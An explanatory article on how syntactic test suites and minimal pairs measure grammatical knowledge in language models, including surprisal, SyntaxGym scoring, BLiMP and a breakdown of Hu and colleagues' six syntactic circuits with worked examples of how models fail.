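# Syntactic test suites for language models and the breakdown of errors by syntactic circuit

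## Language models, next-word probability and minimal pairs

A syntactic test suite is a set of closely matched sentences that researchers use to check whether a language model has learned a particular rule of grammar, such as that an English verb agrees in number with its subject. Syntax is the part of grammar that governs how words combine into phrases and sentences. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. The researcher gives the model two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, and compares the probabilities the model assigns.

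In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) assembled 34 test suites, sorted them into six groups by the kind of processing each seems to need, and reported the results as a Syntactic Generalization (SG) score. Whether such a score measures how much syntax a model knows depends on what the underlying probabilities mean.

### Surprisal and perplexity

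Current language models are neural networks, and nearly all are transformers. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token that add up to 1. During training, an algorithm runs the network over a large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the subjects and verbs, so any grammar the network learns comes from learning to predict words.

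Researchers usually convert these probabilities into surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

S(w | C) = −log₂ P(w | C)

Here w is the word and C is the text before it. Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and a word with probability 1 has 0. Each additional bit halves the probability. Because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, the surprisal of a phrase is the sum of the surprisals of its words. In the same way, *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) adds the surprisals of the tokens when a model splits a verb into several. In one of its experiments, on eleven transformers, verbs averaged 5.5 bits where they were grammatical and 11.3 bits where they were not. The difference of 5.8 bits corresponds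 to a probability about 56 times lower.

Perplexity summarises surprisal over a whole text. For a text of N words, it is the probability of the entire text raised to the power −1/N, which equals 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. Suppose a model gives the four words of "The keys are here" the probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. The surprisals are 2, 3, 1 and 2 bits, the average is 2, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Real values are higher than 4. The neural models that Hu and colleagues trained themselves ranged from about 32 to about 530 on held-out newspaper text.

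### Why perplexity alone cannot show that a model has learned a rule

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is "keys", so a model that had learned English agreement would assign "are" a higher probability than "is" after "cabinet". If the model had only learned to match the verb to the nearest noun, "is" would be more probable. That rule works fairly well in ordinary text, where the subject is usually right beside its verb.

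The difference between these two models has little effect on perplexity. Suppose a model with the rule averages 2 bits per word on a 1,000-word text, which gives a perplexity of 4. The text includes the "are" in the sentence above, and the model gives that word a probability of 1/2. If a model without the rule gives it 1/16 and matches the first model on every other word, the error adds 3 bits to the total and raises perplexity to about 4.008.

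Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained a network to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural from only the nouns of a sentence, in order. With this shortcut, it was right about 95% of the time on Wikipedia sentences, without seeing the words that show how a sentence is built. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, added that a model can improve its perplexity in several ways, including by learning stock phrases, meaning and syntax, but that the gains come mainly from the first two. They cited a comparison by Tran and colleagues in which one network had somewhat better perplexity than another but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement sentences.

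Perplexity also mixes grammar with other influences on probability. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky offered the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is nonsense, but English speakers recognise it as well formed, unlike "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". A good language model should still give it a low probability, because text like it is rare. High surprisal may therefore reflect odd content, an unusual word or broken grammar, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) used the same sentence in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* to illustrate why probability and grammaticality are distinct.

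Comparing the probabilities of two sentences can be informative even when both are tiny. In 2000 Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text and found Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed version.

### Structural dependencies, distractors and scope

Linguists describe a sentence as a tree. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" divides into two branches, the noun phrase "the keys to the cabinet" and the verb phrase "are on the table". The noun phrase divides again into "the keys" and the prepositional phrase "to the cabinet". The verb takes its number from "keys", the main noun of the neighbouring branch, even though "cabinet" is closer to the verb in word order, because "cabinet" is further from it in the tree.

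In a structural dependency like this one, two words belong together because of their positions in the tree, however many words separate them. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, gave the example "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks", where the verb is singular even though the word just before it is plural. "Friends" is a distractor, as is "cabinet": a word between two dependent words that could mislead a model relying on nearness. Many papers call a distractor an "attractor", usually when it is a noun that differs in number from the subject.

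Scope is also a matter of the tree. Words such as "ever" and "any" normally need a negative word like "no" to license them, so "No students have ever lived here" is fine and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. It is not enough for "no" to come earlier in the sentence. Marvin and Linzen contrasted these two:

- No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous.
- \*The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous.

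(Linguists mark unacceptable sentences with an asterisk.) The scope of a phrase is everything below the first branching point above it in the tree. In the acceptable sentence, the phrase beginning "no authors" is the subject, and the first branching point above it is the whole sentence, so "ever" is in its scope. In the unacceptable sentence, "no security guards" is inside the clause describing the authors, so its scope ends with that clause and does not include "ever". A model that only checked for a "no" before "ever" would accept both sentences.

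### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences, one acceptable and one not, that differ in one controlled respect. For example, a model passes the test if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Because both sentences share this opening, anything that might make it improbable, such as its subject matter or a rare noun, affects them equally.

Neither verb has to be the model's most probable next word. Gulordava and colleagues ran such comparisons on nonsense sentences and found that the networks never ranked either form first in their vocabulary, but comparing the two forms still worked. Some pairs differ too early for the probability of a single word to distinguish them. The "no students" and "most students" sentences have different openings but the same final words, so Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of the complete sentences.

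That last pair also shows how a minimal pair can go wrong. Marvin and Linzen tested a baseline on it that used only the frequencies of word sequences up to five words long. It chose the right sentence 6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, probably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students", which has nothing to do with "ever". They conceded that this contrast was less successful than the agreement ones because its sentences differ in more than grammar.

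A single well-made pair is also weak evidence, since a model that always gave "are" the higher probability would pass the cabinet test without using the subject at all. Marvin and Linzen therefore used all four combinations of singular and plural for the subject and the distractor. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed transformers through training and found a similar bias. Early on, the models almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", so a test with only singular subjects would have scored them highly. Later the models matched the verb's number to that of the preceding noun, and only after that did accuracy rise across all combinations.

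### Where the method came from

Number agreement is perhaps the oldest probe of syntax in neural networks, going back to Jeffrey Elman's work in 1991 (Studdiford and Misra, 2026, *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*). The present method developed between 2016 and 2019. The models of those years are outdated, and their scores don't show how well current models perform. Most were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory.

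In 2016, Linzen and colleagues built about 1.35 million test problems from Wikipedia sentences. An LSTM trained specifically to predict the number of the next verb erred in 0.83% of cases, and in only 17.6% of cases with four distractors before the verb. An LSTM trained on ordinary next-word prediction erred in 6.78% of cases overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger Google language model, trained on a billion words, still erred in 28.5% of sentences with a single distractor, compared with 32.6% for the smaller next-word model. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction is not enough to teach a network this kind of dependency.

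Gulordava and colleagues soon contradicted that conclusion. They trained better-tuned LSTMs only on next-word prediction, in four languages, and tested them on real sentences and on nonsense sentences made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". In English the networks chose the right form in 81% of the real sentences and 74% of the nonsense ones; in Italian the figures were 92% and 86%. The networks could not have relied on meaning or familiar word combinations in the nonsense sentences. Networks with lower perplexity also tended to do better on agreement (correlations from −0.55 to −0.78, depending on the language), so perplexity is clearly relevant to syntax, but it cannot replace a direct test.

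Marvin and Linzen objected to relying on corpus sentences because hard ones are rare, software that labels the grammar makes more mistakes on them, and the surrounding words may reveal the answer. They instead generated some 350,000 pairs from templates, covering agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words like "ever". An LSTM built to Gulordava and colleagues' specification scored 94% on simple agreement, 57% when a prepositional phrase came in between, and 50%, which is chance, when a clause like "that the parents love" did. They suspected that the corpus sentences had been syntactically easier. The same network design can score well or badly depending on the test sentences, which is a good reason to control them. People tested on the pairs did far better than the LSTM on the difficult sentences.

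Psychologists have long timed people as they read, on the view that readers slow down at words they did not expect. In *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) treated networks as the participants in such experiments, with surprisal in place of reading time. One of their sentences was "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet." Most readers take "brought" as the main verb and slow down at "tripped", which shows that somebody had brought the woman the sandwich. Replacing "brought" with "given", or adding "who was", removes the ambiguity. If surprisal at "tripped" is highest in the ambiguous version, the network had in effect treated "brought" as the main verb. Both English LSTMs showed this pattern, but neither handled reflexive pronouns or words like "ever" correctly.

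Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, tested whether an opening like "As the doctor studied the textbook" creates an expectation of a further clause. When "as" was present, all four models gave the further clause a lower surprisal, but only two gave a significantly higher surprisal to a sentence that stopped at "textbook". A model's probabilities can therefore reflect that "as" permits a further clause without reflecting that it requires one, and detecting this takes both comparisons.

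Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, later spelled out why this works, using "The old man the walls", where "man" is a verb. Call that structural fact X. The phrase "the walls" can hardly follow unless X holds, so its probability is approximately the probability of X given the opening, multiplied by the probability of "the walls" given X. In surprisals the product becomes a sum:

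S(the walls | C) ≈ log₂ 1/P(the walls | X, C) + log₂ 1/P(X | C)

The first term depends on the particular words, and it stays nearly the same when the opening is changed to "The old manned", where the verb is unambiguous. Subtracting one surprisal from the other therefore leaves mostly the second term, the model's expectation about structure. Because the first term varies a good deal between sentences, researchers have to compare surprisals within matched sentences and repeat the comparison over many sets of them.

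In 2026, Studdiford and Misra applied the old agreement test to two transformers that process images as well as text, after teaching them invented nouns. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose from none to three, but it stayed above chance, even when only pictures had shown whether a noun was singular or plural.

### Two meanings of "circuit"

Hu and colleagues sorted their test suites into six groups, which they called "syntactic circuits". Each group contains tests whose constructions seem to call for the same type of algorithm. They chose the groups by reasoning about the sentences, without examining the inside of any network.

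Researchers who study the insides of networks use "circuit" differently, to mean a part of the network. *RelP* (2025), a paper on finding circuits automatically, describes the kind it studies as small, interconnected groups of interpretable features that jointly drive a behaviour, such as subject-verb agreement. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses the phrase "syntactic circuit" in this sense, for neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) that handle a single construction, agreement, in a model called Pythia-1b.

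From here on, "syntactic circuit" means one of Hu and colleagues' six groups of test suites, and "internal mechanism" means the units, attention heads or directions inside a network that cause a behaviour. The terms are kept separate because a model may not use the same parts to handle tests that look alike to a linguist.

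## How a test suite is built and scored

Hu and colleagues took 33 of their 34 suites from earlier studies, which had measured success in different ways. Comparing models across so many suites requires one format for the sentences and one rule for scoring them. *SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) provides such a format, with a website and two command-line tools that run any suite in this format on any language model packaged for the platform. The format's layout comes from experiments on human readers.

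### Regions, conditions and items

A region is a stretch of words whose surprisal the software adds up separately. The platform's running example, "The farmer near the clerks knows many people", has seven regions: "The", "farmer", "near", "the", "clerks", "knows" and "many people". SyntaxGym's *Test suite JSON representation* lists the sum over a region's tokens as the only statistic available. A region may be empty, so that the numbering stays the same when one version of a sentence lacks a phrase that another has.

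A condition is one version of the sentence. The agreement suites combine a singular or plural subject with a singular or plural verb, which gives four conditions:

| Condition | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A: singular subject, matching verb | The farmer near the clerks knows many people. |
| B: singular subject, wrong verb | \*The farmer near the clerks know many people. |
| C: plural subject, matching verb | The farmers near the clerk know many people. |
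| D: plural subject, wrong verb | \*The farmers near the clerk knows many people. |

Psychologists call this a 2×2 design because it crosses two factors with two values each. The distractor ("clerks" or "clerk") always differs in number from the subject.

The four sentences make up one item. Another item has the same structure but different words, such as "The manager to the side of the architects likes to gamble" and its three counterparts. A suite is a set of such items with the same success criterion. According to Hu and colleagues, a suite typically has 20 to 30 items.

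The suite that contains the farmer item has 19 items, and they overlap a good deal. In the copy hosted on Hugging Face, nine items compare "is" with "are". The other ten share five verbs (bring, interest, know, like and enjoy), with two items for each. A few items end differently in their singular and plural versions, such as "is good" and "are playing tennis". These endings don't affect the verb's probability in a model that reads from left to right, because the model assigns that probability before it reaches them.

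The three agreement suites, all adapted from Marvin and Linzen, differ in what separates the subject from the verb. One uses a prepositional phrase, like "near the clerks". The other two use a relative clause, in which the farmer is either the subject ("The farmer that embarrassed the clerks knows many people") or the object ("The farmer that the clerks embarrassed knows many people"). In all three suites, the subject is the first noun phrase in the sentence, so a model that matched every verb to the first noun phrase, without representing any structure, would pass every item.

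### The success criterion

The success criterion specifies which surprisals must be lower than which others. SyntaxGym calls it a prediction and stores it as a short formula. For "The woman plays the guitar" and "The woman play the guitar", the formula is `(2;%mismatch%) > (2;%match%)`, which means that region 2, the verb, must have a higher surprisal in the mismatched version. An ampersand joins several inequalities, and the code on Hugging Face treats it as a logical "and", so every inequality must be true for the formula to be true.

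For the farmer item, the criterion is:

S_A(knows) < S_B(know) and S_C(know) < S_D(knows)

The first inequality is for the singular subject, and the second is for the plural subject. Hu and colleagues write both with probabilities instead of surprisals, which only reverses the inequality signs.

The next table gives surprisals at the verb, in bits, for three imaginary models. All three are slightly biased towards "knows", which has a surprisal of 7 bits, compared with 8 for "know", when nothing else affects the verb. Two of the models also each follow a rule and add 3 bits to a verb that breaks it.

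| Imaginary model | A: farmer … knows | B: farmer … know | C: farmers … know | D: farmers … knows | Inequalities satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the verb to the subject | 7 | 11 | 8 | 10 | Both |
| Ignores the context | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | Singular-subject only |
| Matches the verb to the nearest noun | 10 | 8 | 11 | 7 | Neither |

The model that matches the verb to the subject passes the item, since 7 is less than 11 and 8 is less than 10. After "The farmer near the clerks", it gives "knows" 16 times the probability of "know".

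The model that ignores the context always makes "knows" more probable than "know". That is correct after "The farmer near the clerks", where 7 is less than 8, and wrong after "The farmers near the clerk", where 8 is not less than 7. The model satisfies exactly one of the two inequalities on every item, because whichever verb form it makes more probable is right for one subject and wrong for the other. An item counts only if both inequalities hold, so this model scores 0 on the suite. It would score 50% if each inequality counted separately.

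In the appendix to both the preprint and the published version, Hu and colleagues say that a baseline that ignores context but gives the two verb forms different probabilities "would score 50%". That is correct if each inequality is scored separately. Under the criterion printed directly above it, however, the baseline would score 0, because it would have to make "knows" both more and less probable than "know". The mistake is only in the commentary, since the scoring code on Hugging Face passes an item only when all its inequalities hold.

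Joint scoring is strict, but it discards information. The model that ignores the context and the one that matches the nearest noun both score 0, although they fail for different reasons. Separate scoring would give them 50% and 0%, respectively. With joint scoring, a researcher has to check the surprisals, which the software also returns, to tell them apart.

### What the four versions control for

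A little algebra shows how the second pair of sentences deals with a bias towards the more common verb form. Let f(knows) and f(know) be the surprisals of the two forms apart from agreement, and let m be the number of bits that an agreement error adds. As a simplification, suppose that these effects simply add up. The effect of the shared opening cancels, which leaves:

f(knows) < f(know) + m and f(know) < f(knows) + m

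Both inequalities can be true only if m is greater than the absolute difference between f(knows) and f(know). A frequency advantage for "knows" makes the singular-subject inequality easier to satisfy and the plural-subject one harder by the same amount, so a model that relies on frequency alone can never pass the item.

A model can also be somewhat sensitive to agreement and still fail the criterion. In the table, m is 3 bits and the bias towards "knows" is 1 bit, so the model that matches the subject passes. If m were only half a bit, the model would fail, even though a plural subject would still make "know" relatively more probable. Adding the two inequalities would give a looser test, which requires only that m be above zero. Hu and colleagues use a sum of this kind for one construction, the pseudo-cleft ("What the worker did was board the plane"), because they thought separate requirements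 might be too stringent there.

The distractor prevents a model from succeeding through local word patterns alone. "Clerks know" is more natural than "clerks knows", so a model that relies on neighbouring words is wrong with both subjects. Hu and colleagues designed most of their suites so that a model based on sequences of up to five words could not beat chance, and the five-word models they trained never scored appreciably above chance.

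### What chance means

Hu and colleagues define chance as the pass rate of a model that puts the probabilities of an item's conditions in random order. The agreement criterion has two inequalities that compare separate pairs of values, so by chance each holds 50% of the time and both hold 25% of the time. A suite with one inequality has a chance level of 50%. They estimate that the average chance level across all the suites is about 25%.

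Inequalities that share a term are not independent, so calculating the chance of satisfying them all requires counting the possible orders. The criterion for "any" and "ever" compares four conditions and requires P_A > P_C, P_D > P_B and P_A > P_B. Hu and colleagues give chance as 5/32, about 16%. But four values can be ordered in 24 ways, and five of those orders satisfy all three inequalities, so under their own assumption chance is 5/24, about 21%.

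The paper makes a similar slip for the garden-path suites, which test sentences that first lead the reader to a wrong analysis. Their criterion is that S_A > S_B, S_A > S_C and S_A − S_B > S_C − S_D, and the paper puts chance "somewhere below 25%". Six of the 24 possible orders of the four values guarantee all three inequalities, and two more allow them, depending on the gaps between the values. Chance is therefore at least 25% and at most 33%.

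These errors don't change any model's score, since the chance level isn't used to calculate it, but they affect whether a low score looks better than guessing. A score below chance also needs careful interpretation, because trained networks do not order probabilities at random. A network that passes 15% of the agreement items may have a strong bias towards one verb form that its sensitivity to the subject only occasionally overcomes.

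### From items to the SG score

A model's accuracy on a suite is the share of items on which it meets the criterion. Hu and colleagues then average these accuracies over the suites:

SG score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_J) / J

Here a₁ is the accuracy on the first suite, and J is the number of suites. "SG score" can also mean the accuracy on a single suite, but from here on it means only the average. Every suite has equal weight, so an item in a 19-item suite counts for about twice as much as one in a 40-item suite. Other papers weight the suites differently.

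Hugging Face's *Metric Card for SyntaxGym* scores GPT-2 as an example. GPT-2 passed 15 of the 19 items in the "near the clerks" suite, or 79%. It scored the same on the suite with "that embarrassed the clerks", and passed 12 of 19, or 63%, on the one with "that the clerks embarrassed". Its average accuracy across all 31 suites in the example is 78%. The Hugging Face release has 31 suites and the paper has 34, so averages over the two sets are not quite the same measure.

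### BLiMP: many generated pairs and one inequality

The other widely used design drops the four-way comparison to include far more sentences. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena, including agreement, the licensing of "ever" and questions with "which". Linguists wrote a template for each set, specifying the order of phrases in the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. A program then filled the templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, each labelled with the grammatical and semantic features that decide which words can go together. One agreement pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla".

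A model gets a pair right if it gives the whole acceptable sentence a higher probability than the whole unacceptable one. Because this is a single inequality, a model that guesses scores 50% on average. A model that ignored the subject and always made the singular verb more probable would also score about 50%, provided that half the pairs had plural subjects. Under the joint criterion, the guessing model would score 25% and the always-singular model 0.

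For the same reason, percentages on BLiMP and a SyntaxGym suite are not comparable. GPT-2 scored 79% on the farmer-type items because it met both inequalities on 15 of the 19. It may have met one inequality on some of the other four, so counting each inequality separately would give a score anywhere from 79% to 89%.

### Whole sentences or regions

Gauthier and colleagues argue that measuring only a chosen region is fairer, since words elsewhere in the sentence can distort the comparison. Suppose that after "The farmers near the clerk" a model assigns "know" a surprisal of 8 bits and "knows" 10, so it correctly prefers "know". If "many people" then has a surprisal of 12 bits after "know" and 9 after "knows", the totals from the verb onward are 20 and 19. Comparing whole sentences would therefore favor the ungrammatical one, although the model was right at the verb.

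Comparing whole sentences has an advantage over comparing verb regions when a model splits words into pieces. If "knows" becomes "know" plus "s", the surprisal of the verb region is the surprisal of "know" plus that of "s". This sum can never be lower than the surprisal of "know" alone, so the singular-subject inequality fails no matter what the model has learned. Whole sentences largely avoid this problem. A model that gives "s" a high probability after "know" gives "many" a low one, which raises the surprisal of "The farmer near the clerks know many people". Common verbs usually have a token of their own, so the problem is more likely with rare words and small vocabularies.

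The choice of measure may matter less in practice than these cases suggest. Warstadt and colleagues scored their pairs in other ways and got results that did not differ drastically from those for full sentences. With whole-sentence scoring, researchers also don't have to decide in advance where in the sentence a violation should show up.

### Control against sample size

In a suite of 19 items, each item is worth more than five percentage points. If the items were independent and a model's true pass rate were 79%, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one) would be about 9 points. With 1,000 pairs it would be about 1.3 points. A ten-point gap between two models on one small suite is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The SG score is steadier because it averages over about thirty suites.

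The sentences within each set are not really independent of one another, however. The farmer suite has only six verbs. BLiMP's 1,000 pairs come from one template, so they accurately measure a model's performance on that type of sentence, which may differ from its performance on the phenomenon in general. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) makes this criticism, saying that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers" occasionally turn up, but reply that both members of a pair are equally implausible, so the difference between them still reflects the grammar. This reply addresses the objection about plausibility but not the lack of variety.

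Templates also limit what a benchmark can test. BLiMP's pairs must be equal in length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, so its sets on ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies) cover only special cases. Gauthier and colleagues note that garden-path effects depend on fine details of word choice and on world knowledge, so native speakers have to write those sentences carefully. This is the best argument for small handwritten suites, though it applies less well to the agreement suites, whose sentences derive from Marvin and Linzen's templates.

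To check BLiMP's pairs against human judgement, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people each choose the acceptable sentence in five pairs from every set, the same task the models did. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of pairs, and individuals on 88.6%. They dropped two further sets because the majority disagreed with the label too often. GPT-2, the best of the four models they tested in 2019, scored 81.5% overall. On subject-verb agreement it scored 89.0%, compared with 90.9% for individual people.

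## The six syntactic circuits and the errors each one exposes

Two models with the same SG score may fail on different constructions, and a breakdown by syntactic circuit can show the difference. Hu and colleagues formed the six groups in advance by linguistic reasoning, rather than from patterns in the models' errors. The grouping is therefore a hypothesis, and a linguist could sort the same suites differently. The suites on reflexive pronouns are in the Licensing group, but they also test agreement in number and share many nouns with the Agreement suites. In the released files, one suite from each group has an item that opens with "The architect that hated the pilots".

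| Syntactic circuit | Suites | What a model must get right | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3 | The number of a verb after a distractor | 25% |
| Licensing | 10 | Where "any" and "ever" (4 suites) and words like "herself" (6 suites) can appear | 21% and 25% |
| Garden-Path Effects | 6 | Which sentences mislead a reader partway through | 25–33% |
| Gross Syntactic Expectation | 4 | Whether a second clause has to follow | 25% |
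| Center Embedding | 2 | The order of the verbs when one clause is inside another | 50% |
| Long-Distance Dependencies | 8 | The link between "what" and a missing phrase (6 suites), and sentences like "What he did was eat" (2 suites) | 25% and 50% |

The suites in this list add up to 33, but Hu and colleagues give the total as 34. They count 33 as adapted from earlier work and one as new, while their list has 31 adapted suites and two new ones, both on sentences like "What he did was eat". Their appendix does not describe a 34th suite. It covers only five of the six suites on "what" and missing phrases, and the sixth is in the released files as "fgd_hierarchy". So 33 looks correct. The 34 may come from adding the new construction to a total that already included it, though this is a guess.

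The chance levels in the table also average slightly more than Hu and colleagues' estimate of about 25%. The average over 33 suites is about 28% if "fgd_hierarchy" has the same chance level as the other five suites of its kind.

Hu and colleagues report that their suites cover 16 of the 47 phenomena in a standard introductory textbook by Andrew Carnie, from 11 of its 15 chapters. They count a phenomenon as covered if success on some suite depends on it, even if nobody designed the suite to test it. The suites don't cover yes/no questions, ellipsis or the difference between count and mass nouns, among other phenomena, so a model could score 100% without learning any of these.

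### Agreement

The three Agreement suites use the sentences about the farmer and the clerks. To pass, a model must give the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one after both the singular and the plural subject. Hu and colleagues chose to keep the opening the same and change the verb, rather than keep the verb and compare two openings, which is the design they describe for reflexive pronouns.

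To pass, a model has to retain the subject's number while it processes the words about the clerks. A model that fails has probably used one of the two shortcuts described earlier, either matching the verb to the nearest noun or ignoring the context.

### Licensing

In the Licensing suites, a word can only appear if a suitable earlier word licenses it, and the later word has to be in the scope of the earlier one. Four suites test "any" and "ever", which linguists call negative polarity items. The word "no" can be at the start of the sentence, where it licenses "any", or inside the relative clause, where it does not, as in this adaptation of one of their items:

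- A: No managers that trusted the guard have had any luck.
- B: \*The managers that trusted no guard have had any luck.
- C: \*The managers that trusted the guard have had any luck.
- D: No managers that trusted no guard have had any luck.

The criterion compares the surprisal of "any" in the four sentences:

S_A < S_C and S_D < S_B and S_A < S_B

Changing "The managers" to "No managers" must make "any" more probable, whether or not the relative clause also contains a "no". "Any" must also be more probable when the only "no" is at the start of the sentence than when it is in the relative clause.

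The obvious shortcut is to check for a "no" anywhere earlier in the sentence. Suppose that a model gives "any" a surprisal of 10 bits in a sentence without "no", and that each earlier "no" lowers the surprisal by 3 bits, wherever it is. The surprisals are then 7 bits in A, 7 in B, 10 in C and 4 in D. This model satisfies S_A < S_C and S_D < S_B, and fails only because A and B are tied. Without the direct comparison of A and B, it would pass every item even though it ignores scope.

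The suites do not rule out every shortcut. In all of the examples, the "no" that licenses "any" is the first word of the sentence, so a model that had learned only that "any" is common in sentences beginning with "No" would pass. To exclude such a model, the suites would need sentences in which an initial "no" does not license "any", such as "No guard's managers have had any luck" on a suitable reading, or sentences in which the licensing "no" comes later.

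As calculated earlier, a model passes by chance 5 times in 24, not 5 times in 32. Tuckute and Ikhofua (2020), in *Symbolic Generalization 1*, a set of slides for an MIT course, list the five orders that satisfy the criterion. In order from the most to the least probable "any", these are ADBC, ADCB, DABC, DACB and ACDB. The slides have a question mark after ACDB, but it satisfies all three inequalities.

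The other six Licensing suites test reflexive pronouns, which have to match the subject in number:

- A: The author next to the senators hurt herself.
- B: \*The authors next to the senator hurt herself.
- C: The authors next to the senator hurt themselves.
- D: \*The author next to the senators hurt themselves.

(The published appendix repeats sentence C in place of D, with an asterisk, in all three of its reflexive examples.) There are suites with "herself" and with "himself", and for each pronoun the distractor is in a prepositional phrase or in one of two types of relative clause. Hu and colleagues describe the criterion as:

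S_A(herself) < S_B(herself) and S_C(themselves) < S_D(themselves)

Each pronoun must be more probable after the subject it matches than after the other subject. The released suite that tests "himself" after clauses like "that hated the pilots" uses a different formula, which holds the opening fixed and compares the two pronouns, as the Agreement suites do with verbs. After "The architect that hated the pilots hated", "himself" must be more probable than "themselves", and after the plural opening the reverse must hold.

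This changes which models pass. For example, a model might assign "himself" a surprisal of 9 bits and "themselves" 6 bits when they agree with the subject, and 2 bits more when they don't. It passes the criterion in the appendix, because each pronoun has lower surprisal after the subject it agrees with. It fails the released formula, because after the singular subject "himself" has 9 bits and "themselves" only 8. Chance is 25% for both criteria, but the released one is harder for a model with a strong bias towards one pronoun.

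The appendix's criterion would be hard to apply to the released items because the verb before the pronoun often differs between the singular and plural sentences, as in "The architect that hated the pilots hated himself" and "The architects that hated the pilot embarrassed themselves". Any difference in the probability of "himself" between the two sentences might come from the verbs.

A model that fails on reflexives may have matched the pronoun to the nearest noun, as in the Agreement suites. With the released formula, it may also fail because it gives "himself" a low probability for reasons unrelated to syntax. One item contains "The secretary that hated the officers embarrassed himself", where "himself" correctly agrees in number with "secretary", but a model that associates secretaries with women could still give it a low probability.

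Hu and colleagues found that most of the models they trained did poorly on Licensing, and they suggest this may be because the later word is optional. A subject needs a verb, so text constantly provides evidence about agreement. But a sentence beginning with "No managers" may never contain "any", and most sentences about an author don't contain "herself".

### Garden-Path Effects

In the garden-path suites, all the sentences are grammatical. The question is whether the model's surprisal is high at the point where human readers typically have trouble. Two suites use a verb form that could be either the main verb or part of a shortened relative clause:

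- A: The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home.
- B: The same sentence, with "who was kicked" instead of "kicked".
- C: The same sentence, with "forgotten" instead of "kicked".
- D: The same sentence, with "who was forgotten" instead of "kicked".

In A, most readers take "kicked" as the main verb, so that the child did the kicking, and discover at "found" that somebody kicked the child. The words "who was" prevent this mistake. So does "forgotten", since the past tense would be "forgot". The criterion concerns the surprisal of "found":

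S_A > S_B and S_A > S_C and S_A − S_B > S_C − S_D

"Found" must be more surprising after the ambiguous opening than after either of the clearer ones. Adding "who was" must also reduce that surprise more with "kicked" than with "forgotten", because a reader who sees "forgotten" is unlikely to be misled.

The next table gives made-up surprisals for "found", in bits, for three models.

| Imaginary model | A: kicked | B: who was kicked | C: forgotten | D: who was forgotten | Result |
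|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the form of the verb | 14 | 9 | 10 | 8 | Pass |
| Treats "forgotten" like "kicked" | 14 | 9 | 14 | 9 | Fail |
| Adds up two separate cues | 14 | 9 | 11 | 6 | Fail |

The model that treats "forgotten" like "kicked" has probably learned that a noun and a verb-like word usually make a complete clause, and doesn't distinguish between verb forms. In the model that adds up separate cues, "who was" always lowers surprisal by 5 bits and "forgotten" always lowers it by 3. This model passes both simple comparisons, but "who was" lowers surprisal just as much when there is no ambiguity to remove. Its surprisals therefore don't show that the ambiguity caused the difficulty.

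The other four suites use an ambiguity about where a clause ends:

- A: As the ship crossed the waters remained blue and calm.
- B: As the ship crossed, the waters remained blue and calm.
- C: As the ship drifted the waters remained blue and calm.
- D: As the ship drifted, the waters remained blue and calm.

In A, "the waters" looks like the object of "crossed" until "remained" shows that it is the subject of the main clause. A comma prevents the misreading, and so does "drifted", which cannot take an object. The criterion is the same as before, with surprisal measured at "remained". A second version replaces the "drifted" sentences with "As the ship crossed the sea the waters remained", where the verb already has an object. Both versions also come in a harder form with extra words before "remained", such as "the waters of the Atlantic Ocean". A model that relies on the comma and has not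 learned which verbs can take objects would give "remained" the same surprisal after "crossed" and "drifted", and so fail the comparison of A and C.

A low score on the garden-path suites can have opposite causes. One model may assign so little probability to the misleading analysis that "found" is no more surprising in A than in the other versions. Another may assign a high probability to the misleading analysis in every version, even where "who was" or "forgotten" rules it out. Only the surprisals distinguish these two failures. A high surprisal in A is not a grammatical error, because "The child kicked" usually does begin a sentence about a child who kicked something.

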